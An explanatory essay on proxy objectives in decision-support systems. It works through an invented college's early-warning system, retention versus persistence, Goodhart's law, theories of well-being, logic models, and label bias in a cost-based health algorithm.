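# Proxy objectives and human goods in decision-support systems

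## What a proxy objective is and why advising systems use one

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, ranking or recommendation to a person who then decides. Colleges use such systems to choose which students an adviser should call, hospitals to spot patients who may be developing sepsis, and child welfare agencies to sort incoming reports. Each is meant to serve a human good, such as learning, health or a child's safety. Databases don't record learning or well-being directly, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the good. Continued enrolment is used as a proxy for learning, and a user's approval as a proxy for the quality of a chatbot's advice. A proxy becomes a proxy objective once a system, or the organisation using it, works to raise or lower that proxy.

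### One student, from data to outcome

Harrow Creek is an invented small college with no nursing school. It has bought an early warning system, which flags students it predicts will fail or drop out. The vendor fitted the system's model to the records of five earlier entering classes. Each student's record includes logins to the course website, quiz marks, unpaid fees, and whether the student was still enrolled at Harrow Creek on 15 October of the following year. The model estimates the last item from the others.

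Irene enters in September. In her fifth week her logins fall from ten to three, she misses a quiz, and she owes $400 in tuition. The software uses these figures to calculate a risk score of 0.38, meaning that about 38 in 100 past students with records like hers did not come back. Harrow Creek's cut-off is 0.30, so Irene's name goes onto her adviser's list, and he calls her. He learns that she is working nights to pay her tuition and has decided to become a nurse. He could arrange a payment plan, find her a tutor, persuade her to take a degree that Harrow Creek does offer, or help her apply to the state university. He arranges the payment plan and helps with the application. A year later Irene is doing well at the state university, with most of her credits transferred, but on 15 October the registrar's software records her as "not enrolled".

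The early steps are ordinary practice. Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction* reports that at Georgia State University, someone usually knows within hours when a student logs in less often, misses a quiz or falls behind on tuition. The university monitors hundreds of risk indicators for every undergraduate, and its system generates tens of thousands of alerts a year.

The human good in Irene's case is her education and the working life she wants from it. Harrow Creek's proxy for that good is retention, the share of its entrants who are still there a year later. The target variable, also called the label, is the recorded outcome that the vendor trained the model to predict, here the yes-or-no field for 15 October. The target variable can differ from the proxy. For example, the vendor could have trained the model on whether students came back after Christmas, which is known sooner,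 while the college's board kept tracking the autumn figure. The decision is what the adviser and Irene do after the call, and the score of 0.38 doesn't indicate which of the adviser's options would help her.

Much of the research studies only the score a system produces. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that research should by default cover the prediction as decision support, the final decision, and the outcome. A prediction can have little effect on the decision. In one large pilot they cite, researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

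### Retention, persistence and completion

Whether Irene counts as a success depends on whose definition is used. In the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Persistence and Retention Report* (2026), a student is retained if she is enrolled at her entering institution in the autumn of her second year or has already earned a credential there. She has persisted if she is enrolled at any institution that autumn or has already earned a credential from one. Completion means finishing a course or programme under the provider's own rules, which vary a good deal. In RNL's *2025 Effective Practices for Student Success, Retention, and Completion* (2025), a survey by a company that sells retention services, private four-year colleges tended to measure completion by graduation within 150% of the expected time, while two-year colleges also took transfers into account.

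| Measure | Irene after one year | Irene once she has her nursing degree |
|---|---|---|
| Retention at Harrow Creek | Lost | Lost |
| Persistence | Persisted | Persisted |
| Completion at Harrow Creek | Not completed | Not completed |
| Completion at any institution | Not yet | Completed |

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center found that 77.1% of the nearly 2.62 million students who entered American colleges in autumn 2024 were still enrolled somewhere a year later. The National Student Clearinghouse's *New Persistence and Retention Report Reveals Decade High Rates* puts retention at the same college at 69.1% and transfers at 8%, or roughly 210,000 people. About a quarter of the students whom colleges failed to retain had therefore moved to another college.

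Even a simple count of enrolled students depends on conventions. In its 2026 edition, the Research Center corrected the date rule it uses to identify a student's first autumn term. Although students' behaviour had not changed, the correction increased the national cohorts by 5.5% on average and lowered second-autumn retention and persistence by half a percentage point.

### Why organisations settle for a proxy

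Advising systems use proxies partly because the outcomes colleges care about take years to observe. The Research Center's *Methodological Notes* (2025) on completion describe following entrants for up to eight years, and a college that waited that long to judge an advising tool would have replaced the software by then. In the National Student Clearinghouse's *New Report Gives Colleges First Time Insights Into Student Success*, the Research Center's executive director, Doug Shapiro, calls even the wait for second-autumn figures "too long" for many institutions, and offers first-spring figures so that colleges can find struggling students sooner. A surrogate is an early or inexpensive outcome that people use to estimate an effect on one that is later or more expensive to measure. Surrogates tend to form chains, in which return in spring stands in for return in autumn, return in autumn for a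 degree, and the degree for an education. If any of these is a poor guide to the next, every estimate that depends on that step becomes less reliable.

Measuring learning or well-being directly is also expensive. A college would have to test students in every subject when they arrive and again when they leave, and persuade them to take the tests. It would have to track graduates for years to find out whether their lives were going well. Registrars already record enrolment for their own purposes, and the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse account for over 97% of enrolments at degree-granting institutions in the federal student aid system.

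People also disagree about what an education is for, but a committee that cannot settle that question can still agree that students should not drop out. EDUCAUSE's *2020 Student Technology Report* (2020) found that completing a degree was the most common measure of success among undergraduates, but that most of them named something else. Colleges differed too in RNL's survey, where private four-year colleges stressed spiritual and emotional growth alongside academic work, and two-year colleges stressed readiness for a job.

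Retaining students also raises a university's revenue. Timothy Renick, whose institute spreads Georgia State's methods to other colleges, says in the *Sustaining Change Insights Report* (2025) that the university graduates 3,500 more students a year than it did a decade ago, which brings in an extra $80 million a year in gross revenue. That is about $23,000 per additional graduate, before the cost of the advisers and software.

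A college's financial interest and its students' interests often coincide. According to Insight Into Academia, Georgia State used to drop more than 1,000 otherwise successful students each semester over small unpaid balances, and since 2011 it has made more than 11,000 small grants to clear such debts. Roughly 86% of recipients graduate, and the tuition they keep paying covers the cost of the programme. The 86% figure has no comparison group, and most of these students were on course to graduate anyway, so it is a poor estimate of how many degrees the grants produced. In Irene's case the interests conflict, because Harrow Creek loses her tuition as a result of her adviser's good advice. A college that rewarded its advisers for retention would have given him a reason to withhold that advice.

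### Three ways to fail

A proxy may never have matched the good it stands for. Retention at Harrow Creek has always grouped students who leave for a nursing school with students who leave with nothing to go to, and better prediction cannot fix that. A perfect model would have flagged Irene as certain to leave, and her departure would still have counted as an outcome to prevent. In the best-known case, a widely used American health care algorithm ranked patients by expected cost and so underrated the needs of sick people on whom the health system had spent little.

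Proxy drift occurs when the relation between proxy and good weakens while the system is in use. Suppose that in the year Harrow Creek bought its system, students who stayed learned more than students who left. The college then ties departmental budgets to retention, and some lecturers begin to pass work they would once have failed. More students stay, but the average student who stays has learned less, and the check run in the first year no longer describes the college. Drift does not require cheating, and a change in who applies or a move to online teaching could have the same effect.

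Advice can also fail to change the outcome even when the proxy is sound and the predictions are accurate. Wisconsin's public schools come close to an example. The state's Dropout Early Warning System scores pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their likelihood of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of its data and found that it sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those it rated high-risk. Placing a pupil in the high-priority group may have raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero. One explanation the researchers consider is that schools had too little guidance and too few resources to help the pupils flagged.

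Distinguishing these failures matters because their remedies differ. A proxy that never matched the good needs replacing or supplementing, while one that drifts needs repeated checks against it. Where the advice has no effect, a more accurate model would waste money that should probably go to tutoring, grants or more advisers.

All of this assumes that the model predicts its own target reasonably well, and some models do not. Liu and colleagues cite an external evaluation in which a widely used sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

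### Kerr, Campbell and Goodhart

The worry is much older than advising software. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a catalogue of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in "On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B" that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards may be a sensible way to do so. A college has to stay solvent as well as teach, so a retention target is not in itself a mistake. But this reply defends the managers' incentives, and it gives Irene no reason to want the same incentive built into the software that advises on her case.

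In a 1976 paper, reprinted in an evaluation journal as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid for gains in children's test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the goal.

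Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting measures of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. The economist Charles Goodhart, then presenting papers at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is used for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls meaning this as a humorous, throwaway line. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

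Strathern's version is catchier and stronger than the original. Goodhart described a tendency and said he had only limited empirical observation to support it. Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal". Goodhart's law is best read as the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. This leaves open how quickly and how much its reliability falls, and by what route. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four routes.

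### How common the tools are

Early-alert systems are now routine in American higher education. In the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), 72% of the technology chiefs who responded in March and April 2026 said their institutions had them. Institutions used predictive analytics to forecast enrolment and retention (55%), identify at-risk students early (54%), and personalise advising and support (26%). Only 17% did not use predictive analytics for student success. These figures are rough because only 130 of the 2,379 people surveyed replied, and the stated margin of error of 8 percentage points does not account for the possibility that the colleges keenest on technology were the most likely to respond.

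RNL's poll of 144 institutions in late 2024 found similar results in student affairs, with early-alert systems at 80% of private four-year colleges, 83% of public ones and 88% of two-year colleges. Between 50% and 59% used a statistical model to predict whether an incoming student would persist to the following year. Schools adopted such tools earlier. In a federal survey cited by Perdomo and colleagues, 52% of respondents had some form of early warning system by the 2014–15 school year.

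RNL also found that between 82% and 88% of colleges said they set measurable targets for improving retention. At most of these colleges, retention is a proxy objective in the full sense, a number that the college is trying to raise. Generative AI was less common in advising. Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025) reports that 3% of frontline staff used the AI features in their advising software. The same survey found that fewer than half of students knew their college offered academic advising, and that 29% said they used it.

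## Stating the human good before choosing a measure

A college with a retention target may never have written down what retention is for, or may have written only "student success". That phrase is too vague, because a board can define success as retention, and then the measure can never be wrong. A statement of purpose is precise enough when someone can use it to identify a particular student whom the measure gets wrong. Suppose Harrow Creek writes that its early warning system is there to help each entrant towards an education and a working life that the student would choose, at Harrow Creek or elsewhere. Irene, who left for a nursing degree, is a success by that statement and a loss by the retention figure, and the college can now count cases like hers.

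### When the data settle the purpose

If nobody writes the purpose down first, the available data tend to determine it. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how this happened at an American company they call DataVector, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. A subsidiary, CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

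Staff agreed only that a good lead brought a dealer business. They settled on defining quality as whether a given dealer would finance the person. Predicting that required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and its analysts believed that approval became much more likely above 500. Staff therefore redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500, and the task became predicting who had one. Near the threshold, the data scientist's models did barely better than chance, and the project eventually stopped.

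Each redefinition changed who would benefit. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, an applicant with a score of 480 would have gone to the dealer most likely to lend. Under the 500 rule, the company would have dropped that applicant, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas criticize the team for never explicitly debating the ethics of the choice. They don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. None of the definitions covered whether the loan was good for the borrower. This was one car-finance project, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

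Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight of them in education, about how they chose what to predict. Most started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. They were flexible about validity, meaning whether the target captured what they cared about, but several had a fixed cut-off for accuracy. One would not proceed unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists are stricter about accuracy because it reduces to one number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

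They also defend this improvising, and they have a point. A data scientist on a maths tutoring platform told them that he or she would not test pupils more often even if schools allowed it, because tests take time from a crowded school calendar. A written purpose leaves room for that kind of compromise and gives the team something to check it against.

### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three standard theories: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. They imply different judgments about students who leave.

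Bridget, another invented Harrow Creek student, is passing her business courses when the boatyard where she worked last summer offers her a permanent job. She prefers the work to the lectures and leaves in February. She doesn't plan to study anywhere else, so she counts as lost under persistence as well as retention.

For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Bridget was right to leave if her life as a whole is more enjoyable as a result. Several happy years at the boatyard might not make up for a bad back and no qualifications at forty-five.

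The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your doing anything. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. A college could do something similar on a smaller scale by giving students high marks in easy courses, so that they felt they had achieved more than they had. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they don't aim at it directly, so the pleasure that comes from believing achievement matters in itself may justify that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this example alone.

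*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's definition of a desire theory, on which what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. Bridget wanted the job and got it, so on this theory her case looks like a clear success. Economists came to favour this kind of theory partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings. Companies rely on the same idea when they treat time spent with a chatbot as proof of its value.

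But people choose from what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work as a cook or a gardener and stays in the monastery because he has no conception of either life. Similarly, Bridget may never have met a naval architect. Some desire theorists therefore look to what a person would want if fully informed. On this view, one obvious job for an adviser is to tell Bridget what boatyard workers earn at forty, whether Harrow Creek would take her back, and which degrees lead to designing boats.

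On the informed-desire view, a person benefits only from getting something she actually desires. If Bridget would want a degree once she knew more, but doesn't want one now, giving her the degree does her no good, so the view doesn't give an adviser a reason to override her. Critics also doubt that being well informed is enough to make someone's desires match her good. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, and others think the case refutes the view.

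Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in a way that can't be reduced to pleasure or satisfied desire. By leaving, Bridget gives up some knowledge of accounting and gains a craft, workmates and her own income. Whether she is better off overall depends on what is on the list and how much weight each item has. Colleges act a little like list theorists when they require students to take a science course they don't want. A common objection is that the theory is élitist, because it dictates what is good for people whether or not they enjoy it or want it. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which knowledge benefits a person only if she also enjoys it or wants it. Another is to add autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed way, to the list.

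Harrow Creek doesn't need to settle this argument before it buys software. None of the three theories gives it a reason to treat enrolment as good in itself. Under all three, the college would fail a student by talking her into staying on a course that she disliked, learned nothing from and wanted to leave. A theory of well-being also has no direct moral implications, so even if Bridget's choice makes her life worse, it takes a separate argument to show that an adviser should press her to change it.

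### The student, the college and the public

Tinto (2015), in *Through the Eyes of Students*, distinguishes a college's interest from a student's: "Students, however, do not seek to be retained. They seek to persist." The college wants more of its entrants to graduate from that college, while the student wants a degree, often without much caring which college grants it. Tinto, whose theories shaped much of the research on why students leave, adds that some enter a college already intending to transfer. Tinto's distinction fits Irene but not Bridget, who no longer wants a degree. CCWT (2023), a University of Wisconsin–Madison research centre on the move from college to work, argues in a research brief that the pressure to retain and graduate students leads colleges to overlook the needs of those thinking about leaving.

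The encyclopedia article *College Student Retention* advises anyone defining a dropout to say whether the definition takes the view of the student, the institution or the economy. It defines a dropout as a student who enters intending to graduate, leaves because of "personal or institutional shortcomings", and stays out of every college for an extended period. Irene is not a dropout on this definition, and Bridget is one only if we count wanting to build boats as a personal shortcoming.

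The college's interest can also conflict with the public's. Passi and Barocas quote an admissions example in which a university can either give a poor student a full $20,000 scholarship or split the money among four wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere and who will pay the rest of the fees. Splitting it brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts how applicants respond to discounts would work as intended here, and aid would move from poorer students to richer ones.

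Vendors tend to present all these interests together. EAB's *Improving Student Outcomes with Data-driven Advising and Institutional Transformation* (2019) describes how Georgia State University used Navigate, the company's advising software. Its highlights include a graduation rate 3 percentage points higher than in 2012, eight fewer credit hours for the average graduate, and an estimated $3 million in extra tuition revenue in one year. It also reports that the graduating class of 2014 saved $4 million compared with the class before. The state of Georgia also had an interest, because it had tied part of the university's funding to better student outcomes.

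The graduation rate is popular because it serves all of these aims at once, but that also makes it a poor statement of purpose. If an adviser had talked Bridget out of the boatyard job and she had gone on to graduate, the rate would have risen as much as it does when a small grant enables a student to graduate. The fall in credits, from 141 to 133, is similarly ambiguous. Students save money on courses they didn't need, but some may also have given up an unplanned course that would have changed their minds about a career. The figures are also weak evidence about Navigate, because Georgia State was redesigning courses, adding teaching support and giving out grants in the same period.

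Colleges can even raise their retention figures in ways that harm students. For example, a plan at Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland aimed to encourage struggling first-year students to leave before the official count.

### The program logic model

A programme logic model is a diagram or table that shows how an organisation expects its work to produce results. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) divides it into resources, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what the staff directly deliver, such as a number of meetings. Outcomes are changes in the knowledge, skills, behaviour or status of the people the programme serves. Impact is a wider change in organisations, communities or systems. People read the model as a series of if–then claims, such as "if we have these resources, we can do this work" and "if we do this work, these people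 will benefit".

Here is one for Harrow Creek's advising office, with invented figures. The right-hand column, added to the foundation's basic layout, lists the assumptions most likely to fail.

| Stage | Harrow Creek's advising office | What must be true for the next stage to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Four advisers, student records, the early warning system, a $60,000 grant fund | Advisers have time to call the students on their lists |
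| Activities | Calling flagged students, finding out what is wrong, offering money, tutoring or help with a transfer | Students answer, and trust the adviser enough to explain |
| Outputs | 500 conversations, 80 payment plans and 30 transfer applications a year | The help fits the problem |
| Short-term outcomes (1–3 years) | Students pass the courses they need, and they stay or leave knowing their options | The courses are useful later, and informed choices turn out better than uninformed ones |
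| Longer-term outcomes (4–6 years) | Former entrants have a qualification or a job they want, and can manage their debts | Enough of them settle nearby |
| Impact (7–10 years) | The county has more skilled workers and fewer people repaying loans for degrees they never finished | |

Retention is a short-term outcome, and a college that makes it the target is relying on it to lead to the final human good for students, which is the qualification or job they want. Many programmes trace their effects only part of the way to that good. Miller, Cohen and colleagues, in *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support*, studied an initiative in which better technology was meant to improve communication, leading to more and better advising sessions and then to better academic outcomes. An evaluation can reasonably stop at academic outcomes, but it would be a mistake to treat them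 as the reason for having the programme.

EDUCAUSE Review's *Effective Use of Technologies in Student Advising* (2021) offers a fuller model of student success that includes learning, social support, agency and employment alongside persistence and completion. The model doesn't rank these, so if a college's persistence rate rose while its students felt less in control of their own choices, two people could use it and disagree about whether the advising had worked. The article describes the links in its model as assertions that still need testing.

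Liu and colleagues apply logic models to decision-support systems. They treat a new predictive model as a change to the whole programme, because it alters whom staff see and what they do, and uses money and staff time that could have gone elsewhere. They also borrow the idea of a "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what the organisation would do without the model. A college without one would probably call every student with an unpaid bill or a failed midterm, so the model has to do better than that, not just better than calling students at random.

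### Who should define the good

Jones (2018), in *Advising the whole student*, interviewed fourteen professional advisers at an American public university where administrators had introduced two systems, which he calls Degree Tracker and Forecast. Degree Tracker laid out a fixed sequence of courses for each degree. Forecast rated each student's risk of failing to graduate in their chosen programme as low, moderate or high. None of the advisers used the risk scores strategically. They said that reading a transcript and talking to the student worked better, and several doubted that the data were accurate or up to date.

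The advisers also objected on principle. Nearly all thought they had to know the "whole student", including money, work and family, to give good advice. Most worried that predictions would be self-fulfilling, for example if an adviser who saw a red flag came to expect less of the student. Some feared that busy colleagues would drop high-risk students and concentrate on those who were easier to help. All fourteen put their students' interests ahead of the university's, and one said "we aren't here just to promote the school". When managers reprimanded staff for low usage, some advisers logged in and clicked around so the records would show activity.

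The university also had reasons for its approach. Only about a quarter of its students graduated within four years, including about 30% of white students and 20% of students of colour. Part of its state funding depended on degrees, on-time graduation and persistence. The documents behind Degree Tracker described students as overwhelmed and short of information, and argued that a preset path would nudge them towards better choices. Each adviser had about 300 students, which made it hard to know each one as a whole person.

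Institution-wide measures can also reveal patterns that individual conversations can't. *College Student Retention* gives the example of a college that graduates 75% of its students overall but only 15% of its Native American students. An adviser who treated every student with care might never notice the gap. This is a strong argument for letting the institution have a say, but it supports collecting figures for each group without settling what to measure.

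The advisers have some claim to speak for students, because they hear what students want and their pay doesn't rise directly with tuition, but Jones didn't interview any students. The advisers said they wanted people to make fully informed choices, yet they answered with a firm no when Jones asked whether students should see their own risk scores. Most would allow it only with an adviser there to explain. One said that a student with a 0.01 percent chance of success can succeed. At those odds, 9,999 out of 10,000 students would fail, many after paying for the attempt, and a student deciding whether to try would presumably want to know that. Jones cautions that advisers at another university might welcome such tools.

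A college could instead defer to the students themselves. *Tinto's Theory*, an online summary of Tinto's 1993 work, includes the principle that if students who leave don't regard leaving as a failure, the institution shouldn't either. But Tinto's 2015 article notes that some students aren't clear about why they are at college, and that a small event can lead a weakly committed student to leave. If a student quits in a bad week and regrets it by summer, the college hasn't served them well by simply respecting the decision.

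The most defensible division is probably for students to define their own good and for advisers to make sure they choose with decent information. The institution can set its own aims, including solvency, provided it lists them separately and doesn't present them as benefits to students. EDUCAUSE Review recommends involving students, faculty, advisers and technical staff in defining success from the start. At Harrow Creek, that group should include people who left, because a committee of current students would exclude them.

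### Harrow Creek's statement of purpose

Harrow Creek's statement might read as follows. The thresholds are illustrations, and a college should pick its own before it sees any results.

| Question | Harrow Creek's answer |
|---|---|
| Whose good is this for? | Everyone who enters Harrow Creek, including those who leave |
| What is the good? | An education and a working life that the student would choose with a fair knowledge of the alternatives |
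| What does the college want for itself? | Enough tuition revenue to stay open. The college reports this separately and does not judge advice by it |
| What does the software do? | It helps advisers decide whom to call first |
| What is the alternative? | Calling every student with an unpaid bill or a failed midterm |
| When will we judge it? | After three years, and again after six |

The system has failed if any of these is true at the three-year review:

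- Retention has risen, but entrants are no more likely than under the alternative to be in a course or job that they would choose again.
- More than one in ten of the students who stayed after an adviser's call say that the adviser kept quiet about an option they would have preferred.
- Results for any large group of students, such as those who are the first in their family to attend college, are worse than under the alternative.
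- Most advisers ignore the scores, in which case the college should spend the licence fee on grants.

Bridget counts as a success if, three years later, she would take the boatyard job again and thinks her adviser told her what she needed to know. A classmate turned down a similar job because his adviser never mentioned that he could take a year's leave. He counts as a failure, even though the registrar's software records him as enrolled on 15 October.

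## Choosing the outcome the system predicts or maximises

After an organisation states its purpose, someone must choose a recorded outcome for the model to predict. A choice that looks reasonable can defeat that purpose without anyone noticing. The best-documented example is an American health care algorithm that ranked patients by expected cost.

### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care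 patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th for enrolment.

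To check the scores against need, the researchers measured illness in ways that didn't depend on spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions from the medical record and looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

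Checking the tool's predictions against actual costs would have missed this. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the predictions were about right for both groups. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and a more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced that gap. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' biases.

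The paper's headline result is that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result shows how large the disparity was, but it isn't a forecast of what a better target would achieve. The swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a model can only predict, and a better target would also bring in some sick White patients.

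### The algebra of label bias

Label bias is a difference between the target variable and the good that varies systematically between groups or cases. A simple model shows why it matters. Let need be the cost of fully treating a patient's illness, and let access be the share of that treatment the patient actually gets:

cost = need × access

Suppose group A has access of 1, group B has access of 0.7, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of $10,000 or more. The need required to qualify is the cut-off divided by access:

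- Group A: $10,000 ÷ 1 = $10,000
- Group B: $10,000 ÷ 0.7 = $14,286

Members of group B must be 1.43 times as ill to qualify, even if the model predicts cost perfectly. At the hospital's cut-off, the ratio of chronic conditions was 4.8 to 3.8, or 1.26. If cost rose in proportion to the number of conditions, which is only roughly true, this ratio would imply access of about 0.79.

A gap in access can produce a larger gap in who gets a place. If each group has 1,000 people, with needs spread evenly from zero to $20,000, a $10,000 cut-off admits 500 people from group A and 286 from group B. If a tighter budget raises the cut-off to just above $14,000, it admits nearly 300 people from group A and none from group B.

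If access were 0.7 for everyone, cost would understate need but still rank patients correctly. The harm comes from the difference in access between groups. Dividing group B's costs by 0.7 would fix the ranking, but nobody can estimate the 0.7 without measuring need some other way.

Retention has a similar problem when the mix of transfers and dropouts differs between groups. Suppose that of every 100 Harrow Creek students whose parents went to college, 20 transfer and 10 drop out of education. Of every 100 whose parents didn't, 5 transfer and 25 drop out. A model that predicts retention accurately gives both groups an average 0.30 risk of leaving, although the second group is two and a half times as likely to drop out.

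*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two more examples. Police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which distorts arrest records, and people with poor access to doctors have more undiagnosed illness. The second example also applies to the hospital study, because a chronic condition enters the medical record only after someone diagnoses it. If Black patients had more undiagnosed conditions, the true gap in illness was wider than the study found.

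### What happened with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way but with different labels. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

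| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group, but left it far below 46.5%. The change also made the system worse at finding expensive patients, as the top group's share of total costs fell by 4.4 percentage points.

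The best label depends on what the programme is for. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, which is a good reason to predict avoidable cost. A health system that wants to reach the sickest patients has more reason to predict chronic conditions. Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from a place in the programme. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but a patient with six untreatable conditions might benefit less than one with two that a nurse could help manage.

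Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. That difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. An organisation therefore shouldn't count on the person who makes the final decision to make up for a poor target.

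The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives the reduction as 86%, but the paper reports 84%, which matches its figures. The researchers described the new target as a first step and hoped to include further improvements in a later version of the product.

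### Five ways a target variable can mislead

Cost was a poor measure of need, but a target can also mislead because of what staff did while the data were being collected. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five sources of bias and traces how past decisions and information missing from the data affect both the target variable and the outcome it stands for. The examples from Harrow Creek are invented.

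| Source of bias | How it arises | Example at Harrow Creek |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters | The registrar's software counts Irene's transfer as a loss |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes in the data | Advisers called every student with an unpaid bill and many stayed, so the model underrates the risk from unpaid bills |
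| Selective labels | The records show only what followed the decision that staff made | Nobody knows whether a student who got a grant would have left without it |
| Selection bias | Staff treated some kinds of people differently, so the outcomes under each decision come from different mixes of people | Advisers mostly helped students living on campus, so most evidence about students without help comes from commuters |
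| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | Students who mentioned illness in the family got more help and were also more likely to leave |

Only the first problem arises when a decision can't affect the outcome, as when software estimates the calories in a meal. The other four can arise whenever staff act to change the outcome, which is what advice is meant to help them do.

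Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between predicting how a student would do without tutoring, which a college needs to know when offering it, and predicting how an applicant would do with a loan, which a bank needs to know when offering one. A model trained on past outcomes, without regard to who received the tutoring or loan, may predict neither. They cite research showing that such models underestimate the risk to people who are in danger without help but respond well to it, the people a college would most want to find.

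Child welfare agencies face several of these problems at once. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool wanted to estimate the risk to a child before the county intervened. But the county's decisions affect that risk, and records of some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, exist only for cases that staff chose to investigate.

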